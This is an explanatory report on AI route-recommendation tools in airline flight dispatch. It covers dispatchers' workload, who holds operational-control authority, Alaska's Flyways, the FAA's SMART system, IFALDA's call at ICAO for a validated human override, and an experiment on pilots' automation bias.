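# Human Override and Human-Centric Design for AI in Airline Flight Dispatch

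## What does a flight dispatcher do, and what part does AI now play?

A flight dispatcher plans an airline flight from the ground, releases it for departure and follows it until it lands. Many countries use the title flight operations officer for the same job. Dispatchers work in an airline's operations centre, each with a list of flights to manage. They decide each flight's route, how much fuel it will carry and where it can land if its destination closes.

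Since about 2020 some dispatchers have worked with software that uses artificial intelligence to propose routes. In November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs its air traffic control, extended a planning system from the company that makes this software to the whole country. The International Federation of Airline Dispatchers' Associations (IFALDA) wants international standards to guarantee that people can override such tools, that is, reject, change, reverse or suspend what a tool proposes or does. How useful that power is depends on which decisions dispatchers make and how much time they have to make them.

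### From the weather check to the landing

In July 2021, Alaska Airlines flight 1380 left its gate in Seattle for San Diego at 6:05 a.m., five minutes early. Work on the flight had begun several hours earlier in an office building about a mile away (Fortune, 2021). Such a flight goes through much the same stages at any large US airline.

The dispatcher checks the weather forecasts for both airports, storms along the route, and winds at cruising altitude. The dispatcher also reviews NOTAMs, which are official notices of changes or hazards that affect flights, such as a closed runway, and has to find the few relevant to the flight among many that are not.

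The route is a series of points on the map, with an altitude for each stretch. A route with favorable winds may cross airspace that the military has closed for the morning. The dispatcher also picks alternates, the airports where the flight can land if it cannot use its destination. US rules let a domestic flight go without an alternate only if the forecast from an hour before to an hour after arrival shows a cloud ceiling of at least 2,000 feet and visibility of at least three miles.

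All of this feeds the fuel calculation, which in outline runs:

total fuel = taxiing + flight to the destination + flight on to the alternate + 45 minutes' reserve + extra for holding and surprises

The aircraft's weight limits that total. Dispatchers start from the zero fuel weight, which is the weight of the aircraft with everyone and everything aboard except fuel. Zero fuel weight and fuel together must stay under that day's tightest limit, whether it comes from the aircraft's structure or its performance on the runway in use. If the limit is 150,000 pounds and the zero fuel weight is 126,000, the aircraft can take 24,000 pounds of fuel. A plan that calls for 23,500 leaves 500 pounds to spare, so adding three late passengers with luggage would put the aircraft over the limit.

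Once the dispatcher has a workable plan, they issue the dispatch release, the document by which the airline authorises the flight to depart under stated conditions. The part sent to air traffic control, which contains the proposed route, is the flight plan proper, though people often use that name for the whole release. The release also contains the fuel figures, the payload, any mechanical restrictions, and the forecasts and NOTAMs used to make the plan. *Managing variability*, Munro and Mogford's study of three US airlines, reports that releases for domestic flights were due 60 to 90 minutes before departure, which for a 6:10 a.m. flight means between 4:40 and 5:10. Other people in the airline cannot start their work until the release arrives. Ramp staff, for instance, need its fuel total before they can have the aircraft fuelled.

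The captain reads the release and either accepts it or asks for changes, very often more fuel. After take-off, the dispatcher monitors the flight from the ground and sends the crew new safety information, a task called flight following. If fog closes San Diego while the aircraft is over central California, the captain and dispatcher have to choose between waiting in a holding pattern and diverting to another airport. The fuel the dispatcher planned before dawn limits which of these options they still have.

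### Interruptions and recalculation

Munro and Mogford found that dispatchers rarely do these tasks in sequence. Their study, which came partly out of NASA's Ames Research Center, was a cognitive ethnography, meaning that they watched dispatchers at work to see how they think with the tools and people around them. Over five months they observed and interviewed 15 people, including line dispatchers, chief dispatchers and air traffic coordinators, who had three to 35 years' experience.

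Every plan depends on predictions about weather, passenger numbers and traffic, and any of these can change until the door closes. With each change, dispatchers have to revisit a plan that seemed finished, usually while planning some flights and following others. They revisited fuel most often. At all three airlines, dispatchers tracked their flights on a spreadsheet with one row per flight and an average of 27 columns. When load planners revised a zero fuel weight, the number in its cell changed, but nothing else on the screen drew attention to it. Dispatchers copied the old value into the notes column so they could see at a glance whether the two still matched, but they still had to remember to check.

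Dispatchers also padded their figures. One calculated 270 pounds of fuel for taxiing and entered 300, then rounded up the other quantities in the same way. At one airline, dispatchers routinely added 1,000 pounds to the zero fuel weight so that small late additions would not force a recalculation, but the load planners had already added 1,000 pounds before passing the figure on. On a flight near its weight limit, someone had to remember how much padding the figure included.

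Some of this anticipation relied on personal knowledge. Dispatchers remembered which captains liked extra fuel and planned it in from the start. One dispatcher noticed that a regular flight kept gaining passengers at the last minute, so he called the airport and learned that gate agents were adding connecting passengers from a commuter flight that landed shortly beforehand. From then on, he included their average weight in his initial plan.

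A tool that proposes routes gives dispatchers more changes to handle. If they accept a new route, they have to recalculate the fuel. Figures that look like measurements may also include padding, and software will treat 2,000 pounds of padding as cargo unless its developers know about the practice. Time matters most. "The more flights you give me to work, the more conservative I become," one dispatcher told the researchers, and another said they could add fuel when there was no time to consider everything else. Meanwhile, airlines pressed dispatchers to keep fuel costs down and make room for paying load. The study is small and covers only day and evening shifts, so it leaves out night work, when fatigue affects dispatchers most.

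### Who holds authority over the flight

In aviation law, operational control is the authority to start, continue, divert or end a flight in the interest of safety. Countries divide this authority differently.

In the United States, Sections 121.533 and 121.535 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations make the captain and the dispatcher jointly responsible for planning, delaying and releasing scheduled domestic and international flights. The dispatcher must also monitor each flight's progress, send the crew the information they need for safety, and cancel or replan the flight if either the dispatcher or the captain believes it cannot go on safely as released. Both must sign the release, and they may sign only if both believe the flight can be made safely, so either one can keep the aircraft on the ground. Charter flights come under a different section, which pairs the captain with the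 airline's director of operations. Canada applies a similar arrangement, called co-authority dispatch, to its larger airlines.

International standards permit this model but do not require it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, publishes these standards as annexes to its founding convention. Annex 6, on the operation of aircraft, makes the airline responsible for operational control. The airline may delegate it to the captain, and also to a flight operations officer if its approved method of supervising flights uses one. Annex 1 sets the minimum age, knowledge, experience and demonstrated skill that a state must require of these officers if it licenses them.

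European Union rules take the other option and give authority over a particular flight mainly to the captain. An airline must have a system of operational control but need not employ licensed dispatchers. Staff on the ground may do nearly everything described above without sharing in the final decision.

This difference affects what authority ground staff have to reject a machine's proposal. An American dispatcher who accepts or refuses a suggested route is acting on their own legal duty. In a captain-only system, the planner on the ground has whatever power the airline's procedures give them. The captain has the legal authority but may see only the finished plan, with little sign of which parts came from software.

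### Three kinds of tool

Computers have planned airline routes for decades, and most of that software is not AI in the current sense. A conventional flight-planning system combines aircraft performance tables, forecast winds and airspace rules, then searches for the route that uses the least fuel and time. Skift, a travel-industry news site, lists Boeing's Jeppesen, Sabre's Flight Plan Manager, Lufthansa Systems' Lido Flight 4D and Navblue's N-Flight Planning among the widely used systems. When the system produces an odd route, a dispatcher can in principle trace it to a wrong weight, a stale forecast or a closed airway.

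Developers train a machine-learning recommender on records of past weather, traffic and decisions, and it then proposes routes for new conditions. It can find patterns nobody wrote down as a rule, but the dispatcher may have no single line of reasoning to check. The two methods can be used side by side. Alexandre Feray, whose company OpenAirlines sells fuel-saving software to airlines, told the science journalist Kwon in *Aerospace America* that some problems need a physics-based model instead of a data-driven one.

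Language models, the technology behind chatbots, could condense a long list of NOTAMs or answer questions about an operations manual. But a summary that leaves out a runway closure reads as smoothly as a complete one, so the dispatcher would have to check the original notices to find the omission.

Public accounts of dispatch offices in 2026 mostly describe software that recommends routes. The newest, *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), describes one such tool, Flyways, at Alaska Airlines and says that its maker, Air Space Intelligence, also works with Delta and United. Neither Rose nor Kwon reports that a language model is used in dispatch.

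### Flyways at Alaska Airlines

The founders of Air Space Intelligence came from a self-driving-car startup, where they specialised in predicting how other vehicles would move. In 2018 they visited Alaska's operations centre. According to Kwon, they had expected something out of science fiction but found old green-screen terminals, weather charts on paper and dispatchers flipping between as many as 19 browser tabs. They spent two years developing a product there.

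Flyways gathers the weather, wind and traffic data into one display and projects it forward, so the dispatcher sees the conditions the aircraft will probably meet. The company trained its model on past conditions and the routes dispatchers chose in them. While a dispatcher is planning a flight, the software compares possible routes and sends an alert if it finds a better one. For example, a slight shift in the path might catch a more favourable wind and save seven minutes.

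The dispatcher can accept or dismiss the suggested route. At the time of the trial, a dispatcher who accepted it had to copy it by hand into the Jeppesen system, which the FAA had already approved, Alaska's Pasha Saleh told Skift. If the dispatcher dismisses it, Flyways prompts for a reason, such as weather or a route too close to an area the aircraft should avoid. The company uses these answers in later training but filters some out, because a model that copied dispatchers faithfully would propose only what they already do.

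To apply that filter, someone has to decide which refusals reflect sound judgement and which are mere habit. Some refusals classed as habit will have had good reasons that never made it into the prompt. Besides protecting one flight, a dismissal can change what the software later proposes to other dispatchers, and so can a reason clicked in a hurry.

Dispatchers have little time for each flight. Kwon puts the load at about 20 flights per dispatcher, and US rules normally limit a dispatcher's scheduled duty to ten hours. That leaves about 30 minutes per flight, including the time spent following it in the air, answering the telephone and recalculating the fuel.

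Dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions in the six-month trial. Kwon dates the trial from mid-2020, which fits Fortune's July 2021 report that some dispatchers had used the software for the past year. Skift instead reports a six-month pilot starting around December, which would be about when the paid contract began, in January 2021. If the earlier date is right, the 32% comes from months when the pandemic had greatly reduced air traffic, and suggestions for avoiding traffic would have been less useful than usual. Rose's August 2026 account gives no acceptance rate.

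Even a current acceptance rate would not explain dispatchers' decisions. They may have turned down the other 68% of suggestions because they saw something wrong, because the gain was too small to justify recalculating the fuel, or because they were busy. The rate also doesn't show how closely they checked the suggestions they accepted, which can't be judged without knowing which suggestions were good.

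The savings are better documented, though the numbers come from the airline. Alaska reported saving an average of 2.7 minutes per flight and avoiding 6,866 metric tons of carbon dioxide between January and September 2022. In 2026 it told Rose that Flyways saves tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. The last two figures are hard to reconcile. A Boeing 737, the type Alaska mostly flies, burns about 800 gallons an hour, so even ten thousand hours would use about eight million gallons.

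Everyone involved describes Flyways as an aid. Bret Peyton, who runs Alaska's network operations control, said it "doesn't decide the route" and recalled that dispatchers were sceptical until they saw results. Its role as an aid also explains why it was introduced without a new approval. Phillip Buckendorf, chief executive of the company that makes Flyways, told Kwon that the FAA has nothing additional to oversee because people stay in the loop and the existing process is unchanged. Peng Wei, an engineering professor at George Washington University, added that route planning is not mission-critical and that the FAA reviews the routes anyway.

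That argument is weaker than it sounds, because air traffic control receives the flight plan, which is the route. The fuel, payload and mechanical restrictions are in the release, and the dispatcher and captain are responsible for checking them. A route that controllers accept can still leave the aircraft with too few options if the fuel planned for it is wrong.

Saleh also told Skift that dispatchers could do their job if the recommendations stopped. Those dispatchers had started using Flyways only a few months earlier and had planned flights without it for their whole careers before that. Alaska has now used it for more than five years, and some of its dispatchers may never have worked a busy shift there without it.

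### The FAA's route-management system

The FAA's system is called Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, or SMART. Air Space Intelligence is building it under a 12-year, $875 million contract that the agency awarded in June 2026. On 21 September the FAA began using SMART for flights at the three large Washington-area airports. On 10 November it announced the extension to all 22 en route centres, which control aircraft between airports.

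SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, to predict where demand will exceed capacity. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route centers* (Pope, 2026) reports that FAA specialists in Washington review the data and send SMART's scheduling recommendations to the agency's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre forwards them to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where local managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart.

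The FAA says SMART had helped reroute 180 flights by 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel on each. That is three to four flights a day over seven weeks, in one region. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that more than two dozen members of Congress wrote on 9 October asking for a suspension until the agency answered questions about safety evaluation, training and oversight. They asked specifically about a planned 90-day evaluation and the standards SMART would have to meet before it went national. Ninety days from the September launch would end on 20 December, but the FAA announced the expansion on day 50. Its announcement did not answer the questions about testing and training.

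For airline dispatchers, the change is partly in timing. Airlines and the FAA have often planned from different data, and they may not discover conflicts between their plans until an aircraft is at the gate, taxiing or in the air. FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, a one-page description, presents the system as a shared view of the airspace that lets airlines and the agency agree on routes and departure times before flights leave. If it works that way, dispatchers should face fewer last-minute reroutes, and so fewer of the rushed recalculations that Munro and Mogford observed.

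Flyways shows its suggestions to the dispatcher, who can dismiss them. In the process that Pope and Ryan describe for SMART, however, FAA staff make the choices, and there is no mention of an airline dispatcher. The dispatcher may only learn that a flight has a new route or a later departure, and then has to check whether the fuel, alternates and weight still work. The dispatcher can object, negotiate or hold the flight, because he or she still has a duty to release only a safe flight. But the FAA's description does not explain how a dispatcher would see the reasons for a recommendation, or contest one before it became a traffic restriction.

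NASA's Collaborative Digital Departure Rerouting tool looks for departure routes that would avoid delay and offers them to the airline. NASA says the airline decides whether to use one and then coordinates digitally with air traffic control. This leaves the decision to people who know how much fuel is on board. American, Delta, JetBlue, Southwest and United have taken part in tests of the tool at the two main Dallas airports.

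At an airline that uses Flyways, dispatchers and the FAA planners they confer with now both use software from the same company. If the two products draw on the same forecasts, agreement between them is weaker evidence than it seems, because one bad forecast would cause the same mistake in both.

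## What has been proposed, and who supports or resists it?

IFALDA took its request for a guaranteed human override to the 42nd ICAO Assembly, held in Montréal from 23 September to 3 October 2025. The request is one sub-paragraph of its seven-page paper *Global Standardization of Operational Control in the Era of AI* (2025), dated 12 September. IFALDA was founded in 1961, and ICAO recognises it as an international organisation. It calls itself a professional standards association, not a labour body.

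Most of the paper concerns an older complaint that countries apply ICAO's definition of a flight dispatcher so differently that some dispatchers may do mainly clerical work. IFALDA had raised this at the previous Assembly in *USOAP Protocol Questions to Include Flight Dispatch*, which called for ICAO's auditors to ask governments about dispatch. In 2025 IFALDA repeated that request and offered AI as a further reason to settle who may dispatch flights and with what authority.

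### Four demands in one sentence

In sub-paragraph 3.3(d), IFALDA wants any standards ICAO writes for AI in flight operations to require human-centric design and "validated human override capabilities for all safety-critical dispatch functions". A performance-based risk assessment would set the appropriate levels of human engagement and of threat and error management (TEM).

Human-centric design usually means building a tool around what its user has to notice, decide and do. IFALDA gives no criteria for it, so a vendor could apply the phrase to a screen that shows one finished route and an "accept" button, or to one that shows three routes side by side with the fuel and forecast for each.

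The word "validated" implies that somebody has shown the override to work in realistic use. IFALDA doesn't say who must show it, with which dispatchers, at what workload, or how many failures would be too many. A weak test would only have an engineer confirm that the "reject" button works, while a strong one would check that a dispatcher on a busy night can spot a bad route, reject it and still get a sound release out on time. The demand's value depends mostly on which test a regulator would accept.

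"Safety-critical" is just as open to interpretation. IFALDA lists eleven core functions of a dispatcher, including evaluating NOTAMs, applying the fuel policy, checking crew duty limits and managing air traffic slots, but does not rank them. If all eleven are safety-critical, a slot request needs the same proven override as a fuel calculation. Otherwise, someone has to choose which functions qualify, and that choice could leave the rule with little or no effect. For example, Peng Wei told Kwon that route planning is not mission-critical. If it were excluded for that reason, the rule would not cover route recommenders.

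IFALDA does not say what result the risk assessment should aim for or how to measure it, whereas a performance-based rule states a result and leaves the means to the operator. IFALDA also wants dispatchers to have the override everywhere, but would let their level of engagement vary. If an airline's assessment concluded that a dispatcher need only audit one flight plan in fifty, the dispatcher could still override the other 49 but would have no occasion to do so before those flights left.

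Threat and error management (TEM) is a framework for tracking how crews or dispatchers handle outside threats, their own errors and the unsafe states that can follow. Paragraph 3.3(d) probably means that the assessment should determine which threats and errors a person must handle and which the tool may handle. Its wording implies that TEM comes in levels, like engagement, but IFALDA elsewhere describes TEM as a skill that dispatchers apply in every phase of a flight.

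In its guidance on automated systems, ICAO already advises that people responsible for a task need matching authority and a means of intervening, such as manual override. IFALDA would require an override for every safety-critical part of dispatch, with proof that it works. It would also put the requirement into an ICAO Standard, which, unlike guidance, obliges countries to comply or formally notify ICAO that they do not.

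### The linked requests

Under Annex 6, an airline's method of operational control should suit the complexity of its flying, but the annex doesn't define what that means in practice. IFALDA wants ICAO to define tiers, each with its own staffing and qualifications. These tiers could affect daily work more than the override clause, because a regulator could use them to limit the number of flights per dispatcher, though IFALDA doesn't propose a specific number.

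IFALDA also wants ICAO to keep a human-readable version of the messages dispatchers use, or something that works as well. Aviation is moving these messages from compact text codes, which a trained person can read directly, to XML, a format that labels each item of data for computers. A companion paper, IFALDA's *Global Harmonization of Flight Planning*, returns to the subject in discussing the replacement of the current flight plan format. The request matters for override because a dispatcher who distrusts the software's reading of a weather report needs another way to read it.

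IFALDA also asks for training in the limits and failure modes of AI, including "hallucinations", which are plausible but false outputs. Finally, it wants ultimate responsibility and authority to stay with certified people. In a country that does not license dispatchers, the only certified person may well be the captain, so this request is connected to IFALDA's campaign for common qualifications.

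### How strong are the reasons?

IFALDA reports that in certain countries one person uses automated planning to oversee "hundreds" of flights a day. If true, this is IFALDA's best argument. A dispatcher with 200 flights in a ten-hour shift would have three minutes for each, which is too little time to read a full set of NOTAMs and recalculate the fuel. The dispatchers Kwon described had about half an hour per flight.

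But IFALDA names no airline or country and gives no data. It is unclear whether "oversees" means releasing each flight or watching a screen while colleagues handle the problems, and whether such offices have more incidents than others. Airlines could answer the first question with figures they already hold, such as the number of flights per person per shift and the share of plans that somebody opened before departure.

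IFALDA wrote that current AI systems cannot fully match people in judging ambiguous risks or in handling situations absent from their training data. The claim about new situations no longer holds for AI in general. By late 2026 the strongest systems had solved research problems whose answers nobody knew, and they often completed software work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

The claim is still plausible for dispatch, though untested. A route recommender trained on past weather and past decisions is much narrower than those systems, and their successes don't show how it would behave on the first morning of a volcanic ash cloud. In mathematics and software, a proof checker or a test can also expose a wrong answer at once, whereas a dispatcher who sends a flight towards an airport with a doubtful forecast may not find out for three hours whether the decision was right. Trying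 current tools on unusual dispatch cases would provide evidence either way, but IFALDA cites no such trial.

IFALDA's warning about hallucinations applies mainly to language models and less to route recommenders such as Flyways. IFALDA also says that dispatch needs absolute accuracy, but human dispatchers are not perfectly accurate either. They pad their fuel figures partly because they expect the numbers to be wrong. A fairer standard would be whether a dispatcher makes fewer serious mistakes with the tool than without it. Accountability, the remaining human strength on IFALDA's list, is a matter of law, so better software will not change who is responsible for a flight.

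IFALDA's third argument is that Europe's reliance on control by the captain alone creates a potential single point of failure, especially when communication between air and ground breaks down, because the captain depends on that link for new weather and NOTAMs. Lost communication supports joint authority less than IFALDA suggests, because an American dispatcher with joint authority could not reach the crew either. Joint authority helps most before departure, and even then only if the captain and dispatcher check separately and don't both trust the same software.

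There are also arguments for the European model that IFALDA leaves out. In an urgent situation, it is clear that the captain decides, and the captain is on board, can see the weather ahead and knows the state of the aircraft and crew. An airline can also fit the role of its ground staff to the size of its operation. IFALDA itself welcomes a 2022 decision by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) that requires airlines to train these staff in line with ICAO.

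IFALDA calls the American and Canadian model highly effective but does not offer the comparison of safety records that would settle the matter. Such a comparison would be hard to make because both regions have so few airline accidents that other differences between them would probably obscure the effect of dispatch authority.

IFALDA also cites the Air France 447 and Malaysia Airlines 370 and 17 disasters as proof of the dispatcher's growing importance. They led to or supported better aircraft tracking and better information for crews. Flight 17, shot down over eastern Ukraine in 2014, is the most relevant, since a planner with the right warning could have routed it elsewhere. The three disasters provide little evidence about AI or about who should have the final say.

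### What ICAO did with the request

IFALDA submitted the paper as an information paper, although its heading reads "working paper". It is not binding and put no decision before the Assembly. ICAO's *Technical Commission Report* (2025) lists it among several information papers that the Commission "noted", with no discussion recorded. The Commission treated the companion paper on flight plan formats the same way. By contrast, it sent many full working papers to expert groups for study.

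When the Assembly notes a paper, it neither supports nor rejects it. The Assembly had nearly 700 papers, according to the *Report of the Liaison Officer to the ICAO Air Navigation Commission* (2026) by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation.

Governments with stronger standing also got little of what they asked for on AI. Brazil's *Establishment of a Study Group on the Application of Artificial Intelligence* proposed a group under the Air Navigation Commission, which oversees ICAO's technical standards. The Technical Commission replied that existing groups should first discuss AI within their own fields, and that ICAO would coordinate only common matters such as governance and ethics. Under that approach, flight operations specialists would handle override in dispatch, and IFALDA would have to persuade them.

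The Assembly's Executive Committee considered a wider set of proposals, including Colombia's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Aviation Sector*, which 17 other Latin American and Caribbean states supported. Colombia welcomed the autonomous generation of flight plans with minimal human intervention, a development that worries IFALDA, but it also warned of over-reliance and asked for clear rules and training.

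Some states replied that a regulatory framework would be premature and that ICAO should first agree on a strategic vision. ICAO's *Report of the Executive Committee on Agenda Item 20* (2025) does not name these states. The Committee also urged caution about being "overly prescriptive at this early stage" and left the next steps to ICAO's governing Council. The main resistance to IFALDA's idea was about timing, and no state is on record as opposing a human override.

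Two Assembly decisions overlap only partly with IFALDA's request. In a resolution on human performance, the Assembly told states to consider people's abilities and limits when designing and introducing new technology. It explicitly called for human-centred design only for flight decks, out of concern that pilots were overloaded with information. The Assembly also endorsed a task force on AI, which ICAO assigned to aviation security rather than flight operations.

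ICAO then surveyed governments on AI governance between January and March 2026, and 81 states or administrations replied. Of these, 29 had a governance framework and three used AI extensively. Respondents most wanted help with guiding principles and with safety assurance and certification, and they named the lack of international standards as a key difficulty.

When ICAO presented the results, it said the Assembly had recognised the need for a strategic vision first, but the Committee's own report attributes that view only to some states. The results went to a working group on innovation under the Air Navigation Commission. The two possible next steps were to keep studying or to propose a task force to begin on high-level documents. Neither step would by itself produce a rule on override.

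As of December 2026, validated override for dispatch remains a proposal. The next public event is a symposium in Dubai from 1 to 3 February 2027. ATC News' *Save the Date* (2026) advertises it with the question of who is responsible when AI shapes aviation decisions. ICAO's next Air Navigation Conference follows in October 2027.

### Pilots, American dispatchers and airlines

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents European pilots, and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) have made more detailed design proposals than IFALDA. In *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, they say AI should offer a pilot options, never a fixed outcome. The pilot should see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in them, then choose one or none and personally start any action. They also say pilots must be able to override any automation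 that receives input from AI. The two groups reject "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can trace, on aircraft and in safety systems, air traffic control and maintenance.

They argue that whoever is accountable for a result must keep a matching degree of control over it, and they fear that divided responsibility would tempt people to protect themselves instead of choosing the best course. They also want collective payment when companies build products from data that pilots and other staff generate. Their list of accountable people names pilots, controllers and maintenance personnel, but not dispatchers.

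The US Airline Dispatchers Federation (ADF) represents dispatchers, whose role American law already protects, and it asks for less. ADF's short statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI should augment, not replace, the judgement of certificated dispatchers, and that regulation should keep pace while preserving human oversight. It proposes no test and does not mention override. ADF's members can already refuse to sign a release, so their more pressing concern is that they might still sign releases while software makes the judgements behind them.

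Airlines pay for both fuel and dispatchers. In *Flight Planning in the Digital Age* (2024), their association, IATA, named lower fuel burn, lower emissions and better punctuality as the three main reasons for more automated planning. IATA expects software to file flight plans automatically, in step with the airline's schedule, and the dispatcher to become a "flight manager" who coordinates systems and negotiates with air traffic control. Software could also propose route changes during flight, subject to approval by the dispatcher, the crew or both.

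IATA does not foresee the end of the dispatcher's job. It describes one future in which dispatch is the primary decision maker and another in which it is a support function, and it recommends the first. That role is nominally larger than the shared authority IFALDA praises, but if flight plans are filed automatically, dispatchers may spend the day handling exceptions.

All these bodies want a person to keep judging the software's output, and none defends a system that people cannot overrule. IFALDA and the pilots' groups are also wary of opaque systems and hallucinations. They disagree about what should happen when nobody intervenes. Under the pilots' rule, the software takes no action until a person picks an option. With automatic filing, a plan can reach air traffic control before it has been seen by a dispatcher, who then has to notice any fault and find time to withdraw the plan.

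IATA also argues that quick and effective decisions after departure will not be possible without automated tools. If IATA is right, an override must do more than let dispatchers reject the software's answer, because they may have no workable way to produce another.

IFALDA and the pilots' groups also disagree on whose override should prevail. IFALDA wants a human override for dispatch functions and criticises concentrating authority in the captain, while ECA and IFALPA want the pilot to remain in control of the choice. The two aims can coexist before departure if the dispatcher and captain share authority. If the captain alone has authority, he or she can overrule a ground planner who rejects the software's route.

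## How well do people catch a flight-planning tool's mistakes?

Whether IFALDA's override would make flights safer depends partly on whether dispatchers can tell when to use it. In experiments with flight-planning tools, people have caught some bad advice and missed a good deal of it. In the most direct test, from the early 1990s, a computer proposed a route between two severe thunderstorms. Of the ten airline pilots who were immediately shown this route, four decided to fly it. Ten other pilots had to draw their own routes, and one drew a route between the same two storms.

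Brittleness is a tool's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not foresee. The usual protection is to leave the final decision to a person. Automation bias weakens that protection. It is the tendency to accept or be steered by a tool's output even when other evidence should count against it.

### The Flight Planning Testbed

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) compared three versions of a tool for changing a flight's route after take-off, a job that pilots, dispatchers and air traffic controllers share. Thirty pilots from eight major airlines volunteered, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version. Each session took three hours, about half of it training, leaving about 20 minutes for each of the four cases. The pilots thought aloud as they worked,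 which let the researchers follow their reasoning.

All three versions had the same two screens. One showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and the forecast for an hour ahead. The other listed turbulence and winds along each leg and compared up to four routes by arrival time, fuel remaining and distance.

In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence, and the computer worked out the altitudes, time and fuel. The on-request version also let the pilot set limits on turbulence and precipitation, then ask for the shortest route within them. The automatic version had both functions and also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened, using the strictest limits of no turbulence and no precipitation. The researchers told pilots using this version that they could accept the suggestion, keep the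 original route or develop their own.

All the pilots worked through the four cases in the same order. This table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group chose the tool's route or, in Cases 2 and 4, went around the storm on the same side as the tool's route.

| Case | The tool's suggestion | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reasonable, but close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
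| 2 | Good | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | Poor | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Slightly shorter, with some risk | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### The bad suggestion in Case 3

In Case 3, a flight has just left Cheyenne for San Antonio on a summer afternoon. Thunderstorms are scattered along much of the route, some reaching 43,000 feet, and the aircraft can climb no higher than 33,000. It can detour to the west or the east, but both detours have problems.

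Layton and colleagues chose this case, based on real weather data, because they knew the tool would handle it badly. The tool treated the forecast as certain, so it counted a predicted gap between two storms as clear air, and its eastern route went through that gap. Summer storms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and these two could have grown until they met. The route also passed very close to the predicted position of an intense storm.

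The limits on turbulence and rain made this worse. Few users would expect the setting that looked most cautious to produce the more dangerous route, but it did. The tool proposed the eastern route when a pilot asked for no turbulence and no rain, because the forecast gap met both conditions, but it proposed the safer western route if the pilot allowed a little of each. The automatic version used the setting that allowed neither.

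Six of the ten pilots in the automatic group rejected the faulty suggestion, as did seven of the ten who could request one. Most pilots caught the mistake, but an airline that relies on its staff as the last check would want a much higher rate.

### Why looking at alternatives did not protect people

The records show that nine of the ten pilots in the automatic group worked out detailed routes on more than one side of the storms, so at least three of the four who chose the eastern route did not simply accept what the computer gave them. Only five pilots in the sketching group and three in the on-request group worked out routes on more than one side. All thirty pilots looked at the radar.

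The pilots' mistake was in how they compared the routes. Several in the automatic group started with the suggested eastern route and then worked out a western one. They rejected the western route only because moderate turbulence was forecast at some altitudes over its last third. They had no third option in mind, so they accepted the suggestion. Psychologists use the term "elimination by aspects" for discarding an option because it fails on one point instead of weighing it as a whole against the others.

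The eastern route was never tested as strictly. The screen showed turbulence as a single word for each leg, so a pilot could spot it at a glance. The danger on the eastern route was that the forecast might be wrong, and pilots had to think of that for themselves.

One pilot in the automatic group compared the tool's suggested route with the original before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, found moderate turbulence forecast up to 29,000 feet on its last third, and returned to the suggestion. In the interview afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route to the one he had just picked. A pilot in the on-request group also found turbulence late in his western route, but he kept the route and raised the aircraft's altitude on that leg.

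Drawing a route by hand did not guarantee a good comparison either. The one sketcher who chose the eastern route planned leg by leg. Zoomed in on the area around Denver, he saw storms forecast south of Pueblo and turned east to avoid them, although the current weather showed none there. From then on, he kept picking whichever next leg looked best and never compared the eastern and western routes overall. When the researchers interviewed him, he too preferred the western route.

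Case 1 shows most clearly what sketching added. Thunderstorms lay across the route from the Portland area to Northbrook, near Chicago, and all thirty pilots went north of them. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with a search function took the computer's route, which passed fairly close to the storms. Only two pilots in the sketching group took that route, and six chose one further north.

Pilots who sketched their own routes had to decide partway along whether to turn towards the destination or continue past the storm. They zoomed in, saw how close turning would take them to the forecast storm, and wondered what would happen if the storm moved. Of the twenty other pilots, 18 looked at a finished route on the national map and concluded that it was fine. None of the routes in Case 1 was a mistake, but pilots who received a finished route skipped the step at which the sketchers had begun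 to doubt the forecast, and that doubt mattered in Case 3.

Layton and colleagues had predicted in general terms that automatic suggestions would make pilots think less about uncertain forecasts, but they admit they did not realise that Case 1 would produce this effect. They consider "overreliance" too shallow an explanation because the same tool affected people differently depending on the storm they faced.

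### When the tool was right

Any tool would look harmful if it were tested only on its bad suggestions. In Case 2, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a line of storms to the north or the south. The southern storm looked smaller, but the flight would have headwinds on that side and tailwinds to the north. Four of the ten sketchers went south, compared with one on-request pilot and nobody in the automatic group. The southern routes burned about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers never opened the wind map, and several pilots in the study did not know how to read it.

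Sketching routes was also laborious. In Case 3, two pilots each made six attempts before settling on a route. Another pilot chose a route east around the entire storm system, which burned 24% more fuel than the western route. Some aircraft would not have that much extra fuel.

So the automatic suggestion prevented one kind of poor choice and encouraged another. Suppose a tool gives good advice in 99 storms out of 100. If the rates in Cases 2 and 3 held, showing its suggestions immediately would spare about 40 flights an eight-minute detour. In the one bad case, it would raise the chance of a poor route from 10% to 40%. That trade-off might be good if the poor route meant a bumpy ride, but terrible if it meant flying into a severe thunderstorm. Average savings in time and fuel would look much the same in either case.

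Case 4 had no single right answer. A storm near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans, was drifting northeast. Going north of it saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, about 2%, but put the aircraft on the side the storm was moving towards. Ten of the thirty pilots chose the safer southern route, including two in the automatic group, who rejected the tool's suggestion. Both choices were reasonable, so rejecting the suggestion didn't mean a pilot had caught a mistake. The dismissal rate for Flyways is hard to interpret for the same reason.

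### How much can thirty pilots show?

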